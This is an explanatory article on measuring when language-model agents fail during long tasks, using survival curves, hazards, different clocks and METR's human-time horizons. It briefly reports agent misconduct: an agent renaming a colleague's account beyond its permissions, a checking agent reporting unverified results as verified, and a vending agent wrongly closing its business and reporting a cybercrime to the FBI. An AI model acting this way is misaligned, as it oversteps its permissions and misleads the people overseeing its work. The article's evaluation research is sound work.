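# Measuring when language-model agents fail or stop on long tasks

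## Agent runs, survival curves and hazards

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, searching the web and filling in forms. Developers give agents tasks that take dozens or hundreds of steps, and they usually report a success rate, the share of attempts that ended in a correct result. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics concerned with the time until an event, can describe what happened before an attempt ended. Doctors use it to study the time from treatment to relapse, and engineers use it to study the time until a part breaks. For agents, the event is usually a failure, and the analysis describes when in a task failures happen and how the risk changes as the task goes on.

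### One run, from instruction to score

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the first instruction to the last action. Each run is a loop. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) describes this loop for agents that do clinical calculations and hospital paperwork, and the description fits agents in general. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a context from the instructions, a description of the available tools, and as much of the history as the harness keeps. The model generates a response to that context. Often the response is a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as run a command or query a database. The harness executes the call, records the result (the observation), and checks whether any stopping condition holds. If none does, it builds a new context that includes the observation and repeats the loop.

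An agent consists of a model and a harness, and changing either one changes the results, so a failure curve always describes a model in a particular harness. Wang, Zhao and Ding ran five open-weight models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. The harness and how well it suited the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. The effect can be larger in software engineering. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a benchmark, Claw-SWE-Bench, in which the choice of harness shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4, with the prompt, budget and grading held fixed.

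The harness also enforces the budget, a limit after which it stops the run whatever state the work is in. *Setting Limits*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, lists the usual kinds of limit: elapsed time, working time (which leaves out waiting for busy servers), messages, turns, tokens and money. A token is roughly a word or part of one, and a turn is one response generated by the model. The page's examples include 15 minutes, 300 turns and two dollars. Limits exist because an agent can get stuck with no realistic prospect of finishing, or issue a command that hangs forever. A run that hits its limit still gets a score, nearly always "incorrect".

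Finally, a grader scores what the run produced. The grader may be a set of automatic tests, another language model or a person. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. If an agent finishes by reporting that it has booked a flight, that report is part of the transcript, and the outcome is whether the reservation is in the database.

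*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) recounts an agent's run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited. For 81 turns it reported that it was waiting, until the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. This counts as one failure in a success rate, the same as a run that did everything correctly but could not start the server on the final step.

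### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose two agents each attempt a 20-step task 100 times, and each succeeds 50 times. Suppose also that any failure ends the run. These numbers are invented.

| Steps | Agent A: failures | Agent A: runs left | Agent B: failures | Agent B: runs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 40 | 60 | 2 | 98 |
| 6–10 | 6 | 54 | 3 | 95 |
| 11–15 | 3 | 51 | 5 | 90 |
| 16–20 | 1 | 50 | 40 | 50 |

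Most of Agent A's failures happen at the start, perhaps because it misreads the instructions or cannot get the tools working. Of the 51 runs that reach step 16, 50 succeed. Agent B rarely fails until the last quarter of the task, when 40 of its 90 remaining runs fail.

A user would treat these two agents differently. If each failure falls at the end of its block of five steps, A uses 325 steps on failed runs and B uses 915, so restarting A after an early failure wastes little work. A reviewer who checked at step 15 would learn a good deal about A, since most of the runs that eventually fail would already have done so, and much less about B. If the task had consisted of only its first 15 steps, A would have scored 51% and B 90%.

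Agents with similar numbers of failures can fail at different points in a task. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave eight models an artificial 20-step test in which the agent could take a small reward at any step or hold out for a larger one at the end. Taking the small reward counted as failure. GPT-OSS-20B and Devstral-Small had similar numbers of labelled failures (1,363 and 1,183), but GPT-OSS-20B's were concentrated near the beginning, while Devstral-Small's peaked early and rose again in the last six steps. The test has little in common with office work or programming, so it is weak evidence about how either model would behave there.

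### The survival function and the hazard

Let T be the step at which a run fails. The survival function, written S(t), is the probability that a run has not failed by the end of step t:

S(t) = Pr(T > t)

The survival curve starts at 1 and can only stay level or fall. In the invented example, both agents end at S(20) = 0.5, which is their success rate. At step 5, Agent A is at 0.6 and Agent B is at 0.98.

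The hazard, h(t), is the probability that a run fails at step t given that it has not failed before:

h(t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t)

The hazard at a step is the number of runs that fail there divided by the number still running when the step begins, so runs that failed earlier are not counted in the denominator. Taking each block of five steps as one interval, Agent A's hazard falls from 40% to 10%, then 5.6%, then 2%. Agent B's rises from 2% to 3.1%, then 5.3%, then 44%.

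To survive three steps a run has to survive the first, then the second, then the third, so the probabilities multiply:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

*Reduction techniques for survival analysis*, a methods review, gives the same product and notes that the step-by-step form is particularly useful when time is naturally discrete, as it is when measured in agent turns. In the simplest case, 100 runs begin and 10% of the remaining runs fail at each step.

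| Step | Runs at the start | Failures | Runs left | S(t) | h(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 0.900 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 90 | 9 | 81 | 0.810 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 81 | 8.1 | 72.9 | 0.729 | 0.10 |

If each run has a 10% chance of failing at every step it reaches, a batch of 100 runs will have, on average, 10 failures at the first step, 9 at the second and 8.1 at the third. The number falls because fewer runs remain at each step, and fewer than half are left after step 7. The risk to a run that is still going stays at 10%, so a chart of falling failure counts does not show that the agent gets steadier as it works.

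With a continuous clock, such as seconds, the chance of failing at one exact instant is zero, so the hazard becomes a rate. Over a very short interval of length Δ, a run that has not yet failed fails with probability of about h(t) × Δ. Surviving a long stretch means surviving all the short intervals in it, each with probability 1 − h(t)Δ. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and for small x the logarithm of 1 − x is close to −x. As the intervals shrink, then, the logarithm of the survival probability becomes minus the sum of all the little risks. That sum is the cumulative hazard, H(t), the area under the hazard curve from 0 to t, and

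S(t) = exp(−H(t))

In *Survival Analysis Part I*, an introduction for cancer researchers, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) suggest reading the cumulative hazard H(t) as the number of events expected per individual by time t if the event could repeat. They also point out that the survival function and the hazard can each be derived from the other.

Discrete and continuous hazards are easy to confuse. A discrete hazard is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, but a continuous hazard is a rate and can. At two failures per hour, for example, a run has a chance of exp(−2), about 14%, of lasting an hour. A loss of 10% of runs per step corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.105 per step, because exp(−0.105) is 0.9. Over three steps the cumulative hazard is 0.316, and exp(−0.316) gives the 0.729 in the table. Using 0.10 as the continuous rate would give 0.741. This error is small here but larger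 at higher risk, as in Agent A's first block, where a 40% loss corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51.

When the hazard is constant, the survival curve is exponential, as in radioactive decay. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that agents' success rates roughly follow this curve when task length is measured by the time a human would need. Other curves, such as the Weibull, allow the hazard to rise or fall.

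In all these examples the analyst knows how every run turned out, but often some outcomes are unknown. A run is right-censored when observation stops before the event being timed, which leaves only a lower bound on when the event would have happened. If a harness stops a run at step 40 before it fails, the run might have failed at a later step or never.

### Where the methods come from, and how agents strain them

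Much of this vocabulary comes from medicine, where a study nearly always ends while some patients are still well. Clark and colleagues use a trial of 164 lung cancer patients to show why timing matters. In the trial, 81% of patients given radiotherapy alone relapsed, compared with 69% of those also given chemotherapy. Clark and colleagues call these percentages potentially misleading because they ignore how long patients were in remission before relapsing. The median time without relapse was 232 days with radiotherapy alone and 402 days with both treatments, a gain of more than five months that the percentages don't show.

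Engineers arrived at the same quantities under other names. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency, has entries for the "reliability or survival function" and the "failure (or hazard) rate". The chapter also separates products that get repaired from those that don't, a distinction that is hard to apply to agents.

Unlike a death or a burnt-out bulb, an agent's mistake can be reversed. For example, an agent can break a program at step 12, read the error message and fix the program at step 13. A common rough calculation ignores this. It assumes that each of a task's N steps has an independent probability p of being correct, so the chance of a perfect run is p to the power N. If p is 99%, that chance drops below one half at 69 steps. In their dependability study, Wang and colleagues treat this figure only as a baseline, because an agent that recovers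 can succeed after an error, and because errors may depend on one another.

In one small model, a run is either clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never recovers, about 10% of runs have avoided final failure after 100 steps. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, the figure is about 60%. The parameters are made up, so these results aren't evidence of how often real agents recover. They do show that long-run survival can change sixfold while the rate of first errors stays the same. An analyst therefore has to decide whether a survival curve measures time to the first error or to final failure before interpreting it.

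An agent can end its own run by submitting its work, whereas patients do not normally end a trial by announcing that they are cured. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines an agent as a system that decides, among other things, whether to keep acting, ask for information, check its progress or stop. The decision to stop may well depend on how the work is going. If an agent gives up when it is stuck, the runs that were most likely to fail end before the failure is observed. This violates an assumption of the standard methods, which Clark and colleagues describe for patients by saying that those who drop out at a given point should be as likely to have the event later as those who stay. A correct submission also takes a run out of the group that can still fail, so on tasks of varying length, the runs remaining at step 50 are partly those with more left to do.

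An agent can attempt the same task repeatedly from an identical starting point, whereas a patient has only one course of illness. Evaluators routinely repeat tasks because outputs vary from run to run. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. Repetition lets evaluators restart the same case with a longer budget or a different harness, which no doctor can do. But it means that runs are clustered by task. Fifty successes in 100 runs might come from 100 tasks that each have an even chance, or from 50 tasks the agent always solves and 50 it never does, and evaluators can't distinguish these cases from a single run of each task. The medical experiment by Wang and colleagues produced 8,025 runs, but they cover only 107 tasks, with 75 runs each. Treating all the runs as independent would overstate the precision of estimates for new tasks.

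## Clocks: human working time, steps, tokens and elapsed time

The survival curves so far measure time in steps. An analyst could use tokens, minutes or dollars instead and get differently shaped curves from the same runs, because the amount an agent uses varies from step to step. Studies of AI progress often use another measure, the time a skilled person would need to do the task.

### What each clock counts

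| Clock | What it counts | What can change it when the work stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Steps or turns | The agent's actions, or the model's responses | How much the agent does in one action |
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | How much history the harness sends back each turn |
| Elapsed time | Minutes since the first instruction | Server speed, slow programs, people who take time to reply |
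| Cost | Money spent on the model and its computers | Prices and discounts |
| Human time | Time a skilled person needs for the task | Who that person is and what they already know |

A step has no fixed size. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, read agents' transcripts for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They report that GPT-4o sometimes wrote a script one line at a time, with a separate command for each line, on a task where o1-preview edited the file directly. If both models made the same mistake near the end of the script, GPT-4o would make it many steps later than o1-preview.

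Elapsed time matters to anyone waiting for a result, but it depends on the equipment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the example of a fast mode for one of its models that generates text 2.5 times as quickly. A run in that mode takes fewer minutes, even if the transcript is identical.

The cost of an agent run can be compared with the wages of an engineer doing the same task. Kwa and colleagues priced an engineer's work at $143.61 an hour and found that more than 80% of successful agent runs cost less than a tenth of what a human would have cost. For a one-hour task, a tenth is about $14.

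Unlike the other clocks, human time is a property of the task, so it is the same for every run and does not advance as the agent works. An analyst can use it to compare success on short and long tasks, but cannot meaningfully say that a run failed "after 40 minutes of human time" unless somebody has also timed people on the separate parts of the task.

### The same failure, early and late

In an invented example, an agent's run has 40 turns and lasts an hour. In the first nine turns, the agent reads some files and runs a test suite that takes 45 minutes. At turn 10, in minute 51, it misreads the test results and deletes code it needs. It spends the last 30 turns, which take nine minutes, on repairs but never recovers.

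The failure comes a quarter of the way through the run on the step clock and 85% of the way through on the elapsed clock. For the token clock, suppose that each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the history and that the harness sends the whole history to the model every turn. The first turn then uses 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000, and so on. The total is 55,000 tokens by the failure at turn 10 and 820,000 by the end of the run at turn 40, so the failure comes about 7% of the way through.

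What a budget cuts off also depends on the choice of clock. A 50-minute limit would have stopped this run before the analyst could see it fail, while a 30-turn limit would have stopped it well after the failure.

Events within one run occur in the same order on every clock, but which of two runs fails sooner can depend on the clock. For example, a run that fails at turn 30 after 20 minutes lasts more turns but fewer minutes than a run that fails at an earlier turn after more than 20 minutes. If one agent produces many runs of the first kind and another produces many of the second, which agent lasts longer depends on the clock. The shape of the hazard also depends on the clock, because a 2% risk at every turn is not a constant risk per minute if some turns take a second and others take 45 minutes.

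Outside changes can be just as unevenly spread in real runs. The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" took 98 actions, but Wang and colleagues point out that only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. The agent spent the last 81 turns waiting, so both changes came in roughly the first sixth of the run, and an analyst counting outside changes would consider the run over by that point.

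### Required and realised horizons

In their dependability study, Wang and colleagues distinguish the required horizon, which is the amount of work a task needs if it goes well, from the realised horizon, which is the amount the agent did. They note that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

In a simple model, an agent retries each operation until it succeeds, and each attempt has probability p of success. The agent then needs 1/p attempts per operation on average. A task with 20 operations takes an average of 25 attempts at p = 0.8. It takes 80 only if p falls to 0.25, meaning three in four attempts fail.

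If an analyst finds that runs of more than 60 steps fail more often than runs of fewer than 30, the reason may be that longer tasks are harder, or that runs get longer when they are going wrong. The number of steps a run takes, its realised horizon, is partly a result of the errors the analyst wants to explain. It can also understate the length of the task, as when an agent gives up on a long task after five steps.

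To study the effect of task length, an analyst needs a measure that is fixed before the agent starts, such as human working time. This measure still needs a rule for what counts as a single task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* requires a task to be a coherent piece of work that cannot easily be split up. By this rule, solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Debugging a complicated system for several hours can be a long task, because each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

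### How METR gets a human time

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To measure how long the tasks take humans, METR hires professionals from these fields, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. For the main group of tasks in the original study, METR recorded the professionals' screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other participants. An automatic scorer determines whether each attempt succeeded.

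METR then discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For n runs, this is the nth root of the product of their times, which is equivalent to averaging the logarithms and converting back. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary mean is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues preferred the geometric mean because human times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and because it predicted agents' success better. In a later note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimates that ordinary means would be about 25% higher.

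Some tasks rely on an expert's estimate of human working time because nobody attempted them or too few people succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share at 29% of the 228 tasks, or about 66. Measured times are rarest among the long tasks. When METR released the suite, it had them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

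For a handful of machine-learning research tasks, METR instead sets the human time at eight hours, because people had eight hours to get the best score they could. Its threshold for success is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

These times depend on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues tested a few issues from METR's own code repository. Maintainers fixed them 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors did. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The agents' success rates were consistent with what the contractors' times predicted, but lower than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

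On short tasks, some of the measured time has little to do with how hard the task is. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Timing people is also expensive. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes predicting human time from how well models do on a task, so that each new benchmark would not need its own human study. These predictions could help describe new benchmarks, but an analyst who used them to study how agents' success falls with task length would partly be comparing model performance with itself.

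### People who gave up or ran out of time

For the largest group of tasks in the original study, METR based its human times on 286 of about 460 human attempts. It excluded the rest because they had failed or had other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for dropping failed human attempts. First, estimating how people's chance of success rises with time spent would take many more attempts. Second, many people failed for reasons that do not apply to an agent. Some lacked the expertise, and others seem to have got bored or been interrupted. The pay scheme also encouraged some failures, since a stuck contractor could earn more by guessing quickly and moving on to another task.

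Averaging only the successful attempts makes human times come out too short. Suppose five people try a task. Three finish, in two, three and four hours, and two stop after six hours without finishing. The geometric mean of the three successes is 2.9 hours. If the other two would have finished after 8 and 12 hours, the geometric mean for all five would be 4.7 hours. Those two times are unknown, but both must be more than six hours, which puts the mean above about 3.9 hours.

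Survival analysis can use the time someone spent before quitting as a lower bound on how long the task would have taken them, and METR acknowledges in its note on limitations that this would raise its estimates of task length. But some of these bounds carry little information. If someone quits after ten minutes to take a better-paid task, we learn only that the first task would have taken them more than ten minutes. Standard methods also assume that quitting is unrelated to how much longer the task would have taken, which is not true of people who stop because they are stuck or of agents that give up.

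A commentary on the programming blog emptysqua.re objects that METR tests people and agents differently, because the human times include only people who persisted and succeeded, while agents are judged on how often they succeed. This would make a direct comparison unfair, but METR mainly uses human time as a scale of difficulty, which would still work if all the times were too short by the same factor. However, the error probably grows with task length. People often succeeded in fewer than half of their attempts at the longer tasks, so Kwa and colleagues have less confidence in those times and expect they may be too short. If so, the results underestimate how good agents are at long tasks.

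Kwa and colleagues also scored the people the same way as the agents. Contractors paid to spend up to eight hours on a task had a 50% time horizon of about an hour and a half. The researchers consider this artificially low, for the same reasons that led them to drop the failures.

### How noisy the times are

In March 2026, METR published a measurement of how much human completion times vary. It compared the times of different people who had completed the same task, and found that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's "true" length, defined as the geometric mean that many successful attempts would converge to. METR also examined tasks that experts had estimated before people completed them, and found that 80% of the estimates were within about a factor of four of the true length.

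These figures come from a log-normal model, in which the natural logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Its standard deviation is 0.78 for a single attempt and 1.05 for an estimate. In a bell curve, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, which gives a factor of exp(1.28 × 0.78) = 2.7 for attempts and exp(1.28 × 1.05) = 3.8 for estimates. So if a task's true length is two hours, 80% of attempts should take between about 44 minutes and 5.4 hours.

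Averaging n successful attempts reduces the standard deviation to 0.78/√n, so the factor is about 2 with two successes and 1.65 with four. Nguyen and Fithian give about four attempts per task as typical, and not all of these succeed. An expert's estimate does not benefit from this averaging. One estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of 3.8, and an eight-hour estimate that is wrong by exactly that factor could belong to a task of about two hours or one of about 30.

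Errors in estimated task lengths have a limited effect on long-run trends because the tasks range from about a second to 30 hours. A threefold error on one task hardly matters when comparing models whose abilities differ a hundredfold. It matters much more when comparing two recent models, whose results may differ only on a few long tasks with mostly estimated lengths.

METR's noise figures also leave out the error from dropping failures, since they describe disagreement among people who finished. Dropping failures makes human times too short, while noise tends to make the longest recorded times too long, because a task can rank among the longest just by getting an unusually high measurement. Both errors affect any success curve based on these times, and it is hard to tell which is larger when so few of the long tasks have measured times.

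### Time horizons and time spent working alone

METR uses human times to calculate an agent's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. In its note on limitations, METR puts the horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR warns against interpreting this to mean that the model can work unattended for nearly five hours.

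Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. According to METR, they largely save time by taking fewer actions, because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. METR does not publish agents' running times because they vary so much with the set-up and the company serving the model.

The confusion is understandable, since developers also use "time horizon" in the other sense. OpenAI's guide to its coding agent, *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, uses the term in connection with agents staying coherent for longer.

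Anthropic's study of autonomy timed how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. (Anthropic calls each such stretch a "turn", although that word usually means a single model response and a stretch can contain many of them.) The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. Anthropic suggests that the mix of work may have changed because the number of users doubled and the holidays ended.

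These stretches are far shorter than Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon, but Anthropic says the two numbers are not directly comparable. The horizon measures the difficulty of test tasks in human working time, while the stretches measure elapsed time on whatever users asked for. A stretch can also end without a failure. When Claude stopped by itself, the most common reason (35% of cases) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Users can also cut a stretch short, and experienced users did so in about 9% of stretches, compared with 5% for new users. The longest stretches grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic doubts that better models fully explain the growth.

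More recent data measure length in steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four human prompts, and each prompt led to around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Prompts from people whom a classifier rated as novices at the task led to about 5 actions, compared with about 12 for experts. The study covers only interactive sessions. Runs that a person starts and leaves alone, or that another program launches, could look quite different, and Anthropic describes them as a substantial share of activity.

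OpenAI has published totals per user instead of the length of each run. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, report that the median OpenAI employee who used Codex on June 11, 2026 had it running for 2.5 hours that day. At the 99th percentile, the figure was about 71 hours. The total can exceed 24 hours because the study adds together agents that run in parallel. Seventy-one hours is equivalent to about three agents working around the clock, but it doesn't show that any one of them ran for long without help. The study also counts pauses of up to 30 minutes between responses as running time and leaves out longer ones, so a 25-minute wait for a program is counted in full and a 35-minute wait isn't counted at all.

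The same study estimates how long users' requests would take a person to complete. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual users who made at least one request worth more than eight hours of human work rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. A language model made these estimates from the text of the requests, whether or not the agent completed them. Epoch AI, a research group, used a similar method on code that 41 core contributors had added to OpenAI's public Codex repository. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which someone contributed included work that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

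## When a run has failed

A survival curve needs one failure time for each run, but several moments in a failed run could count as that time. The agent makes an error. From some later point on, it does not recover. A symptom appears, such as an error message or a wrong answer. A person, a monitor or the agent itself may detect the failure. Finally, the run ends.

An error and its first symptom can be many steps apart. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, describe a run in which an agent using GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository, a folder whose history the program git records. At step 2, the agent ran a command to enter the repository. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. By step 6 it was building the site in the wrong folder, and it never went back to check. The first symptom came at step 23, when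 the agent tried to save its work to the repository and got a message from git that there was no repository there.

Zhao and colleagues call step 6 the lock-in, the point after which they observed no successful recovery. They do not claim recovery was impossible, and in this run the agent could still have moved its files at step 10 if it had checked where they were.

### Dating the "Alex Turner" run

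The agent in the "Alex Turner" run took 98 actions. If each of its 81 turns of waiting was one action, it did everything else in the first 17.

| Definition of failure | Action | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First error | Between 1 and 17 | The agent chose to rename its account instead of searching for Turner |
| Lock-in | About 17 | It had messaged the wrong person and began to wait |
| Visible symptom | About 18, or 98 | The first turn of waiting, or the end with nothing copied |
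| Detection | Never | Nothing in the run flagged a problem |
| End of the run | 98 | The run stopped after 22 minutes |

The lock-in date depends on hindsight. On any of the 81 turns, the agent could have looked for the right colleague and continued the task. An analyst who defines failure as the moment success became impossible would therefore have to place the failure near the end of the run.

The symptom can be dated in two ways. Wang and colleagues, in their dependability study, describe the waiting itself as how the failure showed, but under their rules for labelling other runs, the symptom occurs at the step where the agent gives its wrong output as final, or at the end of the run if it never does so.

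The date also depends on what counts as success. The task did not authorise the agent to change user accounts. If a successful run must stay within its permissions, this one failed when the agent renamed the account, regardless of what it did later. If success only requires a copied repository and a running server, the run could still have passed after the renaming.

### From the first error to the symptom

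Zhao and colleagues located these moments in 1,184 failed runs by seven models in three harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then read each run and decided the final ones. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The decisive error, meaning the one that led to the failure and not necessarily the first, came at a median of step 7. Lock-in came at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16. The median failure time therefore ranges from 7 to 27 steps, depending on which moment counts as the failure.

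The medians for decisive error and lock-in are five steps apart, but the median time between the two within a run was one step. Subtracting one of these medians from another therefore does not give the typical gap. In 39% of the runs, the error left no step in which to recover, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. The median for visible signs also covers only the failed runs that showed one, so it makes symptoms look earlier than they are across all failures.

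Detection depends on the monitor and the information it has. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening parts of runs, without the outcome, and asked whether each run had already locked in. When it answered yes, it was right 82% of the time. But it identified only 18% of locked-in runs when given just the task's name, and 29% when also given the task's main requirements. It flagged fewer than one failure in ten before lock-in. A curve of detection times from this monitor would therefore mostly reflect how well the monitor detects lock-in, rather than when lock-in happens.

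Wang and colleagues analysed 95 runs from six multi-agent systems. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts by teams of agents to answer research questions, and 7 came from a second collection. A language model, Claude, read each run in full and filled in a record with 38 fields. It placed the origin of the failure at the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final result.

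In the Who&When runs, the median origin came 18% of the way through, and the median gap from origin to symptom was 67% of the run. In a 33-step run, that would put the origin at about step 6 and the symptom about 22 steps later. Many runs were much shorter, so the median gap was only 5.5 steps, although the longest was 126.

Who&When also has human labels for the decisive mistake, defined as the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. The model placed the origin of the failure before that step in 37 of the 88 runs, by a median of three steps, at the same step in 40, and after it in 11. When the origin was earlier, it was usually because a plan or list of facts already contained a wrong assumption, which the decisive step acted on. Both labels can be right, because the origin and the decisive mistake are defined differently.

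Of all 95 runs, 72% contained evidence against the error before the symptom appeared. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it. In one run, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

The 88% comes from a sample that contains only failures, so it does not measure how often agents ignore evidence in general. If an agent notices the evidence and fixes the mistake, its run will probably succeed and be left out of the sample. Zhao and colleagues also looked at successful runs and found error signals about as often in those (74%) as in failed ones (72%). Agents responded to at least one signal before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed ones.

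### How far to trust a model's dates

Wang and colleagues have no second set of human labels made under their own rules, so they cannot say how often a person following those rules would choose the same origin as the model. Their main check compares the model's choices with the decisive steps that people labeled in Who&When. The model came within one step of the human label in 66% of the short runs and 45% of the long ones. Two random guesses would come that close about 31% of the time in a nine-step run and 9% in a 33-step run, the median lengths of the two groups. The agreement is well above chance, but in more than half of the long runs the model's choice was still at least two steps from the human label.

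The model rated its own confidence as high for only 38 records. The sample was also not random and left out the longest logs, where it is likely to be hardest to tell when an error occurred.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared their model judge with people on 40 runs. They report a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But their judge had to name the type of failure, and a model that can name the type may still be poor at finding the step where the run failed.

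Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, asked six leading models to find the first mistake in runs that people had labelled. The best of them chose the right step in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. The results do not transfer directly to Who&When, where most runs are shorter and a mistake is defined differently, but they are a reason to treat the median of 0.18 as a rough estimate.

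Human annotators also disagree. Rahman and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.73 on which step was the first mistake. Zhao and colleagues report at least 0.94 for their three dates, but their annotators worked from a model's draft, which may have made their answers more alike.

### Failures with no turning point

The human labels in Rahman and colleagues' study come from a corpus of 2,518 runs: 1,851 on command-line tasks, 565 on software engineering and 102 on biological data analysis. The researchers released part of this corpus as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. A step counts as a mistake if the agent commits to a decision rather than just reading something, the decision is wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and it leads away from any path that could still solve the task. A run with a mistake can still succeed if a later step makes up for it.

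About 43% of the failed runs had no single first mistake, because the failure built up gradually. A survival analysis of first mistakes would have no event time for these runs. Dropping them would leave a curve that describes only failures with a clear beginning, while counting them as never having failed would make the agent look more reliable than it is.

Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found a decisive error in every failed run, although most of the TRAVERSE corpus also comes from Terminal-Bench. They labelled errors in hindsight, which may partly explain the difference. Unlike Rahman and colleagues, they can date a failure to a reasonable choice that turns out to be fatal.

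The last step of a failed run often doesn't show that the run failed. Annotators labelled the last step correct in 84.1% of the failed software and command-line runs.

The studies also differ on what counts as detection. Rahman and colleagues report that agents never noticed their first mistake in 38.5% of runs, which implies they noticed it in most. In Wang and colleagues' sample, something flagged a deviation in only 31% of runs. Rahman and colleagues count any later acknowledgement in the agent's reasoning, including one prompted by an error message, and include runs that went on to succeed. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in about one run in seven.

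### When a business has failed

Some tasks have no final answer that can be marked wrong. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, ordered stock by email and set prices. The harness ended a run after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the fee for ten consecutive days.

In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent tried to stock the machine before its order had arrived. It treated the resulting errors as a system failure, and at message 245 it announced by email that the business was closing. When the daily fee charges continued, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI. The run continued to message 1,076. The agent put its remaining money at $476, enough for another 238 days of fees, so the run was far from triggering the bankruptcy rule even though the business had collapsed.

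Backlund and Petersson also recorded the number of days until sales stopped. Averaged over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales lasted 102 days, or 82% of the run, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's lasted 8 days, or 13%. A person who played for five hours was still selling when the session ended after 67 simulated days. The person's figure is therefore right-censored, and it does not show that Sonnet's business outlasted the person's.

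We can identify the last sale only once a run is over. A rule applied during the run has to wait for some number of days without sales, and the result depends on that number. Suppose an agent sells until day 30, sells nothing for two weeks, sells again from day 45 to day 60, and then sells nothing until the run ends on day 70. Under a ten-day rule, the run counts as failed on day 40, before the business recovers, while under a 20-day rule it never does. An analyst looking back from the end would date the failure to day 60.

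An agent can recover after a run appears to have failed. One agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash declared at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it worked out that its products had been delivered, then restocked the machine and made some sales.

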